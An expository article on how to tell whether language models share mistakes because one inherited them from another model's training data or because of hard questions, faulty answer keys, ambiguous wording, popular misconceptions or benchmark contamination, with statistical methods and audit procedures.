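# Telling inherited errors from hard questions and common misconceptions when language models make the same mistakes

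## What a shared mistake can and cannot show

Large language models learn to write by predicting the next word across very large collections of text. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Different models often fail on the same questions, and when they do, they often give the same wrong answer. One model may have learned the mistake from text that another model wrote. Models can also share a mistake without any such link, because the question is hard or badly worded, the answer key is wrong, or people often make the same mistake in print. The models' answers alone look much the same in each case.

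### Teachers and students

When models share a mistake, there is reason to suspect copying because developers now train models on a growing proportion of synthetic data, meaning data that a model produced. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the usual procedure, in which a strong model receives a few examples and writes many more, developers filter the new ones, and another model trains on what remains. The model that supplies the data is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. Distillation means training a student to reproduce the teacher's outputs or its predicted probabilities.

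With access to the teacher's probabilities, a developer can adjust the student until its own probabilities for the next word come close to the teacher's at every position in the text. In its simplest form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{t} D\big(q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the teacher's distribution over next words, $p_\theta$ the student's, $x_{<t}$ the text before position $t$, and $D$ a measure of how far apart the two distributions lie. Companies that sell access to a model usually expose only its text, and the student then trains on that text as it would on any other. Mistakes travel by both routes, though matching probabilities carries more of them. A teacher that gives 60 percent to one wrong date and 30 percent to another passes on both leanings, whereas a single written answer passes on one date.

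An inherited error is a mistake that a model makes because it trained on text or predictions from another model. Such a model, called a student, also makes mistakes that this training did not cause, and van Duijn and colleagues note that small students often fail on rarely mentioned facts.

At least one case of an inherited error is well documented. Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Maps*, traced the ancestry of 15 families of models and found the case in the technical report on Claude 4, a model family from Anthropic. An early version of Claude 4 repeated hallucinations (fluent false statements) that Claude 3 had generated. Anthropic worked out that it had accidentally scraped Claude 3's text from the web and trained on it. Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data as Anthropic could, so they start from the model's answers.

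### One question, three wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms, DeepSeek one about algebraic methods in interactive machine learning, and Llama one about learning and playing games. All three were wrong because they lacked an obscure fact and guessed. This is a shared failure, meaning a question that two models both get wrong, whatever answers they gave. A matching wrong answer is a shared failure in which both models give the *same* wrong answer. If ChatGPT and DeepSeek had both named the same nonexistent dissertation, the match would need a further explanation.

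Shared failures mostly reflect item difficulty, the probability that a stated population of models or people gets a question wrong. *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark for factual hallucination, reports how often pairs of models hallucinate on the same questions. The overlap was 61.6 percent for Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, and many pairs of unrelated models also failed on a common set of hard questions. The overlap doesn't depend on what the models wrote, so it can be high for two models that make up quite different things.

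Agreement between models is even weaker evidence when nobody has marked the answers, because it includes cases where both models are right as well as shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge fixed claims as true or false. In the worst case, 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false.

### Rival causes of a matching wrong answer

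A shared mistake may simply reflect a wrong answer key. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models from four companies to write code and counted the nonexistent software packages they named. An earlier version of the study listed 127 names as invented by all five models. After a fresh check against the live package registries, the list shrank to 104, in large part because 26 of the earlier entries came from correct code. In those cases, the models had used the name by which a program imports a real package, which differs from the package's registered name, and the study had wrongly marked it as invented.

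Ambiguous wording can also cause several models to be marked wrong for the same answer. If a question asks when a film came out and the key has the year of general release, every model that gives the year of the festival premiere will be marked wrong.

Some hard questions also include a distractor, or wrong option, that is especially attractive. *ADAGE* (2026), a multiple-choice test of analogical reasoning in several languages, found that models which miss a question tend to choose the same distractor. In Arabic, the distractors closest in kind to the right answer drew 34.4 percent of the errors, and randomly selected distractors drew 26.9 percent. In Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing, errors were spread almost evenly. Difficulty alone therefore need not produce matching errors, since a model needs some ability at the task before a distractor attracts it.

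Models sometimes choose the same wrong answer for reasons unrelated to its content. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that the largest common pattern across 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When the options were rotated, the pattern stayed with the letter. It depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which shows how easily a single unusual model can create apparent structure in a whole group.

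A popular falsehood is a false claim that many people believe or repeat in writing. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) includes one such claim among its test items, that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. Two models trained on the same human writing can both repeat a popular falsehood even if neither was trained on the other's output.

Exposure to the same benchmark answers is harder to spot. Benchmark questions leak onto the web together with their answers, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that a teacher model that has memorised a benchmark may reproduce it, lightly reworded, when a developer asks it for new training examples. If a leaked answer is wrong, the models that learned it make the same mistake. Two models that have memorised a faulty answer key get full marks until somebody corrects the key, after which both are marked wrong on the same questions.

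The last rival explanation is that the models were built alike, with similar architecture or similar pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons, without deciding between them. Shared gaps in the data may matter as much as shared content. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 55 percent of the nonexistent module names that models produced for the programming language Rust came from more than one model, and suggests incomplete pretraining data as a possible cause. At the extreme, two models share weights, the numbers set by training, and can make the same mistakes without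 any text passing between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama model that handles images with a text-only relative on which it was probably based. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97 percent of the time.

### Three forms of inheritance

In the simplest case of an inherited error, one model trained on the other's output. Claude 4 and Claude 3 are an example. Hong and colleagues found a deliberate case in OLMo 3, an openly documented model whose pretraining data include text from its predecessor, OLMo 2.

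Two models can also inherit the same mistake from a third model, without either learning from the other. This is probably common. Hong and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini among the frequent upstream sources for other developers' training data. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most new open datasets for the later stages of training rework older datasets or distil stronger models. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) traced the descent of such datasets from 83 starting points, and one of its categories covers datasets that keep the original questions but use a stronger model to write new worked answers. Two models trained on one such dataset receive any errors in those answers, and their developers may not know about the shared source. OLMo 3's developers avoided using Llama models directly because of the licence, yet Hong and colleagues followed a chain of datasets from OLMo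 3 back to questions that Llama 3.1 had rewritten.

In the third form, both models trained on web pages that AI systems wrote, and no particular teacher can be identified. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detection errors. The share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. This form is not sharply distinct from direct inheritance. Claude 3's text also reached Claude 4 through the web, and it counts as direct inheritance only because Anthropic could identify Claude 3 as the author.

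### Why agreement does not identify the path

A causal diagram shows why a shared mistake is hard to interpret. The question's wording and options, the human text on which both models trained, leaked copies of the benchmark, and whatever the models have in common in architecture and pretraining can all shape both models' answers. In the diagram, each of these has an arrow to both answers. The answer key has an arrow only to the marks, because it doesn't affect the answers themselves.

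In direct inheritance, a teacher model's mistake passes into synthetic text and from there into a student model's answer. If the teacher is a third model, its mistake can reach both of the models being compared. A popular falsehood can also reach both models from a shared source, but people wrote that source, whereas a machine wrote the teacher's text. AI-written web pages can spread mistakes to both models in the same way, from many anonymous sources.

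Any of the causes shown by arrows into the answers can produce the match at the bottom of the diagram, alone or with others. The match also cannot show which model learned from the other, because model A agrees with model B exactly as often as B agrees with A. Churilov faced both problems in a study of invented package names. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had 344 names in common out of the 1,005 that either produced, far more than any other pair. Shared training data could explain the overlap, and so could similar ways of making up plausible names. Churilov could not separate the two explanations and drew no conclusion about which model might have learned from the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the lowest overlap in the study, so coming from the same company does not guarantee matching errors either.

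Even near-perfect agreement between two models doesn't show how they came to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and knew of no publicly stated link between them. Hard questions are a poor explanation for such a high figure, but a copied model, a common base model or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records would each explain it.

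What agreement shows also depends on what it is compared with. A null model is a statistical description of how often models would agree if neither had influenced the other, and excess agreement is any agreement beyond that rate. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models open-ended requests, such as a metaphor about time, and found an average similarity of 71 to 82 percent between the responses of different models. They mention common data pipelines and contamination by synthetic data as possible causes. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that they compared these responses with pairs of responses to *different* requests, which are bound to look less alike, though Jiang and colleagues describe that figure as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. The re-analysis instead used responses to the same request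 that express different ideas, and concluded that much of the convergence came from answering the same request. Some convergence remained, since the original pairs still passed a high similarity threshold two to three times as often as the new comparison pairs.

### The question as a ratio

Since a match is possible under every explanation, the useful thing to ask is how much more probable this match is if the error was inherited than if it was not. Statisticians call the answer a likelihood ratio. Take a teacher and a student that both got a question wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the student would have given the teacher's wrong answer anyway, with every rival cause at work. Let $c$ be the probability that inheritance, if it took place, makes the student copy the answer. Then

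$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{c+(1-c)\,p}{p}$$

Suppose that $c$ is one half. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and one right one. If all the wrong dates were equally tempting, $p$ would be 1/364 and one matching wrong birthday would give a ratio of about 182. On a four-option question with three equally tempting distractors, $p$ is 1/3 and the ratio is 2. Real distractors are not equally tempting. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. With $p$ at 0.6, the ratio is 1.3, which is very weak evidence.

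Some wrong birthdays are also more likely than others. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates. One was 1 January, which looks like a default that an unrelated model might also give. If a tenth of all wrong answers were 1 January, a match on that date would have a ratio of 5.5. If a widely read web page printed the wrong birthday, $p$ would be close to 1 and a match would be almost no evidence of inheritance. The easiest mistake here is to calculate $p$ as if models that didn't inherit an error could share it only by chance.

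The ratio multiplies the odds one had before looking at the answers. Someone who starts at 1 to 9 in favour of inheritance ends at about 20 to 1 after the ideal birthday match, and at 2 to 9 after the four-option one. Ratios from separate questions can also be multiplied together, but only if the matches are independent, so ten matches that all go back to one faulty web page give about as much evidence as one.

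A shared mistake can have more than one cause. A teacher can pick up a popular falsehood from human writing and pass it on to a student trained on the same writing. The student might repeat the falsehood three times in ten without the teacher's text and eight times in ten with it. It then makes sense to ask how much the teacher's text added, because a yes-or-no answer about inheritance would hide that.

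### What turns on the answer

If the error was inherited, cleaning the synthetic data should help. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes tying every fact the student model is meant to memorise to a real Wikipedia passage, because the student otherwise learns the teacher model's hallucinations. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company retrained Claude 4 on the troublesome prompts with responses based on an earlier Claude that the stray text had not influenced. This removed most of the behaviour, though not all. Anthropic also began to put machine-readable marker strings into the transcripts it publishes, so that developers can keep those transcripts out of future training data.

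Removing AI-written pages from the training data would not help when the answer key is wrong, since the key needs correcting rather than the model. It would also do little against a human misconception, which would remain in the human-written text. For misconceptions, Lin and colleagues recommend training objectives other than imitating web text. Many companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and Hong and colleagues note that doing so can lead to accusations of model theft. A shared mistake is weak support for such an accusation if both models learned it from an old textbook.

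The checks are ordered from least to most effort, and each rules out another explanation for the shared mistakes before the next begins. An investigator first discards questions with wrong keys or ambiguous wording, because they turn correct answers into matching errors and no later statistic can repair that. The next step is to estimate how much agreement the models' accuracy and the difficulty of the questions would produce anyway. If the models agree more than that, the investigator looks at which wrong answers match, since a shared rare answer is much stronger evidence of inheritance than a shared tempting distractor, and then searches human writing for the answers that remain. After that, the investigator compares the suspected student with a reference checkpoint, a version of it saved before the suspected training data was introduced, and with unrelated models, which have no known training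 link to the pair. The final check uses planted errors, which are deliberate mistakes whose spread can be measured. The investigator puts them into a teacher or its data, trains students on the result, and counts how many of the mistakes the students reproduce.

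## Remove questions with wrong or ambiguous answers

The first check removes questions with wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording. Such questions can make two models' correct answers look like a shared mistake. The better the models are, the more these questions distort the result.

### How thirty wrong keys outnumber the real mistakes

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the answer key is wrong for 30 of them. Two models each choose the option that is actually right 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When a model errs, it picks one of the three wrong options at random.

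On the 970 questions with good keys, both models fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which gives about 2.4 shared failures. On a question with a bad key, a model is marked correct only if it errs and happens to pick the option that the key wrongly lists, which has probability 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Each model is therefore marked wrong with probability 0.983, and both are marked wrong with probability 0.967. Thirty such questions give 29.0 shared failures. The total is 31.4, and 92 percent of it comes from the bad keys.

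Matching wrong answers are even more misleading. On about 27 of the 30 questions with bad keys, both models chose the correct answer and were marked wrong. Questions with good keys add less than one match, because two models that err independently pick the same distractor only a third of the time. An investigator would therefore find about 28 matching "wrong" answers, of which about 27 are correct.

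For $N$ questions, a proportion $w$ of wrong keys and a true error rate $e$, the expected number of shared failures is

$$S = N\Big[(1-w)\,e^2 + w\,\big(1-\tfrac{e}{3}\big)^2\Big]$$

As models improve, the first term shrinks with the square of the error rate, while the second grows slightly towards $Nw$.

| True accuracy of each model | Shared failures from good keys | Shared failures from bad keys | Proportion from bad keys |
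|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 155.2 | 22.5 | 13% |
| 80% | 38.8 | 26.1 | 40% |
| 95% | 2.4 | 29.0 | 92% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 29.8 | 99.7% |

Real models' mistakes are not independent, so bad keys cause a smaller proportion of shared failures than in the table. If the two 95 percent accurate models made exactly the same mistakes, the questions with good keys would produce 48.5 shared failures, and bad keys would account for about 38 percent of the total.

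Even so, faulty answer keys can make unrelated models look related. Each model in the example would score 92.2 percent. Someone who trusted the key would expect two independent models with that score to share about 6 failures, but would find 31.

### What audits have found

A 3 percent rate of wrong answer keys is realistic. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average across ten common test sets, after people checked labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 6.49 percent of questions contain errors in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The researchers labelled the errors in a subset by hand, tracing questions to their original sources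 where they could. Reviewers of TruthfulQA disagreed with 6 to 7 percent of its answers.

Badly written questions can be much more common than wrong answer keys. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tried to make "platinum" benchmarks, clean enough that a model could get a perfect score. They gave samples from 15 older benchmarks to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In the 14 text benchmarks, they corrected 26 answer keys and removed 310 of the 3,062 questions as badly written. One word problem, for example, began with ten cattle stalls and then put new cows into "each of the twenty stalls".

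Some failures remained after the cleaning. When a question asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85 percent of the time. These are real shared errors, which the later checks may help explain.

Audits from 2026 found far higher fault rates among the questions that strong models fail. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that uses hidden tests as its answer key. Three experts vetted each problem before the set's release in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and 59.4 percent of these had serious faults. The most common fault was a test that required a particular detail in the solution, such as a function name that the problem never mentioned.

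In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 250 questions from four benchmarks where GPT-5.6-Sol's answer had been marked wrong. They attributed 143 of these failures to the question or its key, 95 to the grader and only 12 to the model. Most of the grading errors occurred because software did not recognise a correct answer in a different form, such as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ where the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$. If two models both give a correct answer in a form the software rejects, they share a failure even though the key is right, so this check has to cover the grading too.

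*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) gave twelve models 3,076 medical questions and found 107 on which all twelve disagreed with the answer key. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 then audited the keys, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined each objection. Objections to 65 of the 107 questions stood. The reviewers judged the key wrong for 18 questions and out of date for one, another answer equally good for 22, and the question itself ambiguous or flawed for 24. Both stages relied on language models, so experts would still need to confirm the 65 objections.

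The key may be right even when models agree on a different answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* covers 71 models, and none of them gave the keyed answer, D, to a question about signature requirements for election candidates. Five of the six answers it shows are B. A wrong key would produce this pattern, but so would a tempting wrong option, and only someone who knows the law can tell which explanation is right.

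### Ambiguous questions

Correcting the answer key does not help when a question has no single right answer. The question may have several defensible answers, lack context or depend on a fact that has changed, and each problem leaves different signs.

If several answers are defensible, experts working separately tend to split between them. Models may split too, or all take the most natural reading. One question in Nananukul and Kejriwal's set asks whether a count of ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of IVF better than age and a hormone level. The answer key is "maybe", but all twelve models answered "yes".

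One useful test is to merge options that mean nearly the same thing. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, asked three lexicographers which dictionary sense a word had in each of 363 disputed examples. All three agreed on 35.5 percent. After closely related senses were merged, their original choices matched on 63.1 percent. Some increase was inevitable, since fewer options leave less room to disagree, but merging senses at random raised chance-corrected agreement by less than half as much.

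If a question lacks context, a careful solver may say that it has no answer, or different solvers may fill the gap differently. A physics question in Ansari and colleagues' audit asked for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of four. Another asked for an electron's time of flight but gave no distance or timing. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the time couldn't be determined from the information given, and was marked wrong because the answer key listed 33 nanoseconds. Two models can also fill a gap in the same way because their training texts usually do, so their answers can match even if neither learned from a teacher model.

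When a fact has changed since someone wrote the answer key, older models should tend to match the key, while newer ones should tend to share an answer that it marks wrong. For example, a key from 2022 would put NATO's membership at 30, but the alliance has had 32 members since Sweden joined in March 2024. The solution is to add a date to the question or drop it. The problem seems small in medical exams, where Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit classed only 3 of its 125 faulty questions as out of date.

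*Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models, found that translated benchmarks are particularly prone to errors because a translation can change which answer is correct.

An investigator can drop an ambiguous question, accept every defensible answer, or repair the question. Ansari and colleagues had experts repair 29 of the 50 questions in one benchmark, mostly by supplying missing assumptions or correcting solutions. The investigator can regrade the existing answers if only the answer key changed, but needs new answers from both models if the wording changed.

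### When both models give the key's wrong answer

When both models choose the answer that a wrong key lists, they are marked correct, so their shared error stays hidden until someone corrects the key. In the 1,000-question example, a model picks the wrongly keyed option on each of the 30 bad questions with probability 1/60. By chance, both models would do so on an expected 30 × (1/60)², or about 0.008, questions. Even two or three such matches would be hard to explain by chance.

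When models give the same wrong answer as the key, the first explanation to consider is that they were exposed to the benchmark, either directly or through a teacher model that had memorised it. The match is weaker evidence of exposure when the wrong answer is tempting, because the person who wrote the key may have believed a falsehood that also appears in the models' training text.

An unusually high score is a rough sign that a model is matching wrong answer keys. In the example, a model that knew every correct answer would score 97 percent, so a score of 99 percent would mean that it had matched some of the wrong keys. *TamilEOT* (2026) applies this reasoning to a speech dataset and puts the ceiling at 97.1 percent.

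Looking only at the suspicious reference answers is more informative. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model of many systems' answers to flag reference answers that were probably wrong. On preference tasks, the choices of one reward model, a model trained to score other models' answers, matched 78 percent of the flagged answers, far more than those of comparable reward models.

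Success on an unfair question is suspicious for the same reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 programming tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release history. When OpenAI then prompted several models to recite benchmark material, Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the task and its official solution word for word.

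Nananukul and Kejriwal tried something similar with medical questions, giving models the first half of each question and asking for the rest. Naming the benchmark did not change how closely the completions matched the originals on average, and near-verbatim completions were rare. These results suggest the models had not memorised the questions word for word, but a model might still have learned an answer without being able to recite the question.

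Correcting the answer keys also tests for memorisation, because a model that had memorised the old keys should lose marks. When Philippov and colleagues corrected 211 labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks and lost 5, which they read as evidence against memorisation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the lexicographers reviewed an example only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 had disagreed with the published label. They would probably never have reviewed a wrong label that GPT-5.5 had memorised.

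### How to review the questions

The reviewers need to see every question on which the models under study share a failure, other questions on which models disagree, and a random sample of the whole benchmark, including questions that every model got right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* can help the investigator choose questions, because it provides public marks for individual questions from 180 models across about a dozen benchmarks. The investigator shuffles all the questions together so that reviewers cannot tell which ones are suspect.

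Experts in the subject then answer each question before seeing the key and without ever seeing the models' answers. A reviewer who knows that both models chose B may look for reasons to accept B. In Ansari and colleagues' review of the 250 failures, physics students saw the model's response and a preliminary review written by AI, which may have made them more likely to blame the benchmark. Philippov and colleagues hid the published label and the models' choices from their lexicographers, but they acknowledge that the screen could have influenced the lexicographers' choices by highlighting senses that earlier annotators or models had identified as plausible.

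The rule for settling disagreements has to be fixed in advance. Philippov and colleagues kept an example if two of the three lexicographers chose the same sense. They kept 307 of the 363 examples, 211 of them with a new label. Of the 56 they removed, 27 had at least two lexicographers saying that no answer was possible, and the other 29 had no majority. The team published every individual choice, so others can apply a different rule. Disagreement is normal even with broader categories. When two physicists reviewed the same failure for Ansari and colleagues, they agreed 71 percent of the time, and a third review settled the rest.

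The investigator should report shared failures and matching wrong answers before and after the review, because these can change a lot even when accuracy barely does. Removing all 125 faulty questions from Nananukul and Kejriwal's set raised each model's accuracy by only two or three points and left the ranking almost unchanged, but it cut the number of questions that all twelve models missed from 107 to 42.

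### Why reviewing only shared failures biases the result

Reviewing only the questions both models fail takes little work, and it works well if neither model was trained on the answer keys. In the 1,000-question example, it would find about 29 of the 30 bad keys. If both models had memorised the keys, it would find none of them, because both models would be marked correct on all 30 questions.

Reviewing only the questions that models miss also reveals little about the rest of the benchmark. Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit found faults in 61 percent of the questions that every model missed, 13 percent of those that divided the four leading models, and none of 60 random questions that every model got right. The 61 percent rate therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Finding no faults in 60 questions is still compatible with a fault rate of about 5 percent, which would mean about 70 faulty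 questions among the 1,448 that every model got right.

Corrections from such a review mostly favour the models, because reviewers never see wrong answers that were marked correct. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) re-marked an image benchmark of pictures that models had failed to identify, accepting only objects that were actually in each picture. The best model gained marks for 26 percent of its original errors. It also lost marks for 13 percent of its original successes, because the old labels had credited it for objects that weren't there, which is the kind of mistake these reviewers can miss.

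Investigators have to compare every pair of models on the same cleaned set of questions, because uneven cleaning can hide a real link. Suppose an investigator removes faulty questions from the failures shared by a suspected teacher and student, but not from those shared by the unrelated models used for comparison. The unrelated models' matches would still include false ones caused by faulty questions, so the difference between them and the suspected pair would shrink.

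### When the reviewer is a language model

Experts are expensive, so some audits use language models instead. For *Jais 3*, three models reviewed candidate questions from 15 benchmark sets with the answer key visible. But a reviewing model may share the mistake under investigation. It would then reject a correct key, and the investigator would discard a question that reveals an inherited error. In the 1,000-question example, only two or three shared failures are real. A reviewer that made the same mistakes would remove them along with the 29 false ones.

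In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, at least eight models agreed on an answer that contradicted the key on 94 questions, and the reviewer independently gave the models' answer on 45 of them. The keys to those 45 could be wrong, or the reviewer could have the same misconception as the models. Telling the second reviewer to defend the key doesn't rule out a shared misconception, because that reviewer may have it too. The researchers released the flagged questions so that clinicians could check them.

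A model judge can also approve a wrong answer key. On one of the image benchmarks in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the model judges missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found.

Adding more models does not help if they make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested a standard method that estimates error rates only from how often reviewers agree, assuming that they err independently. The method can count agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true, and so underestimate how often models are wrong together. Philippov and colleagues found a case where three leading models all chose the same sense of "negotiation" and all three lexicographers chose another.

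The safest use of a language model here is to flag questions for people to judge. If no expert is available, the model reviewing the questions should at least come from a family unrelated to the suspected teacher and student. The investigator can test the reviewer beforehand on questions with well-established answers, after deliberately replacing some of the answers in the key with wrong ones. This shows how many wrong answers the reviewer catches and how many correct ones it rejects. The later checks are also worth running both with and without the questions that only a language model rejected. If the evidence for inheritance appears only when those questions are included, a human expert needs to look at them.

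## Work out how much agreement to expect from accuracy and difficulty

Two models that each get many questions wrong will fail on some of the same ones by chance. After removing the faulty questions, an investigator therefore has to estimate how many failures the two would share if there were no link between them. The simplest null model uses only each language model's accuracy. Adding question difficulty raises the expected number, sometimes enough to make the apparent evidence of a link disappear.

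### Independence given accuracy

Suppose that one model gets a proportion $p_1$ of the questions wrong and another gets $p_2$ wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both fail on a proportion $p_1p_2$. Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula:

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the error correlation. To calculate it, the investigator gives each model a column with a 1 for each question it got wrong and a 0 for each other question, then correlates the two columns. The square roots are the columns' standard deviations. The formula holds for any two models, related or not. The null model adds the assumption that $\rho$ is zero.

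Two models can't both fail on more questions than the stronger one gets wrong. If one model gets 10 percent of the questions wrong and the other gets 5 percent wrong, both would fail on about 0.5 percent by chance, and they can't both fail on more than 5 percent. At that maximum, the weaker model fails on every question that the stronger one fails on, but the correlation between their errors is only 0.69 because the weaker model also fails on questions that the stronger one gets right. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report the correlation as a fraction of the maximum that the two error rates allow.

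A lower error correlation may barely reduce the number of shared failures. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true-or-false claims. For this comparison, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, instead of the models' written answers. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while joint errors rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

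The formula shows why. When Gorbett and colleagues limited the first comparison to families with several models, the product of the error rates contributed 4.9 percentage points within families and 5.1 across them. Only the correlation term was lower across families, at 3.8 points compared with 4.9 within them. Joint errors varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent. Among models of similar size, the drop in correlation was not statistically significant. Ranking pairs by their number of shared failures will tend to put the least accurate models at the top, whether or not they are linked.

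### How difficulty produces agreement

Independence given accuracy would be a reasonable null model if every question were equally hard. Suppose instead that half the questions in a benchmark have a success rate of 95 percent and the other half have a success rate of 45 percent. These rates apply to both models, and on any single question one model's result has no bearing on the other's. Each model gets 30 percent wrong overall, so accuracy alone predicts shared failures on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the questions. The true figure is

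$$\tfrac12\,(0.05^2+0.55^2)=15.25\%$$

The error correlation is $(0.1525-0.09)/(0.3\times0.7)$, or about 0.30, although neither model influenced the other. This is between the averages Gorbett and colleagues found within and across families, so correlations of that size can arise without influence.

On 1,000 questions, the investigator would expect 90 shared failures and find about 152. If accuracy were all that mattered, the count would have a standard deviation of about 9, so the excess would be nearly seven standard deviations. Testing more questions would make the result look even more convincing. The null model is wrong here only because it leaves out difficulty.

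More generally, let $e_1(q)$ and $e_2(q)$ be the two models' chances of failing on question $q$. If their results on each question are independent, the expected proportion of shared failures is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[e_1e_2]=p_1p_2+\mathrm{Cov}_q(e_1,e_2)$$

The covariance is 0.0625 in the example. It is positive when the same questions tend to be hard for both models, and negative when questions that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If one model's easy half were the other's hard half, both would fail on only 2.75 percent of the questions. A teacher that is good at mathematics and a student that is good at law could therefore share fewer failures than expected from accuracy alone, even if the student had inherited some of the teacher's mistakes.

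### Why accurate models agree more in their mistakes

The two best-known studies of shared errors both adjust for accuracy but not for difficulty. Kim and colleagues studied over 350 models. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. They also had 20 models rate the match in 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions.

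On the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often their answers matched. If models chose randomly among the wrong options, they would match 33.3 percent of the time on HELM, where each question has four options, and 12.7 percent of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most have ten. On average, they actually matched 60 percent of the time on HELM and 42.3 percent on Hugging Face. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard beat the random baseline, as did 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM. The baseline is low, however, because it treats all wrong options as equally attractive.

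Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs agreed most. On HELM, two models from the same company gave matching wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy made a much bigger difference. The coefficients imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than two average ones. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy was associated with 5.0 points more agreement, a shared company with 6.6 and a shared architecture with 7.6. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors in the résumé ratings, which Kim and colleagues compared with human ratings.

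Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure they call chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

To get the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$, they take the probabilities that each model gives to the options and work out how often the two would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same figure for two independent models. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and each question has $k$ options,

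$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a positive score means they agree more. Different wrong answers count as disagreement. An older measure, error consistency, gives a perfect score to two models that are always wrong, even if they never give the same answer.

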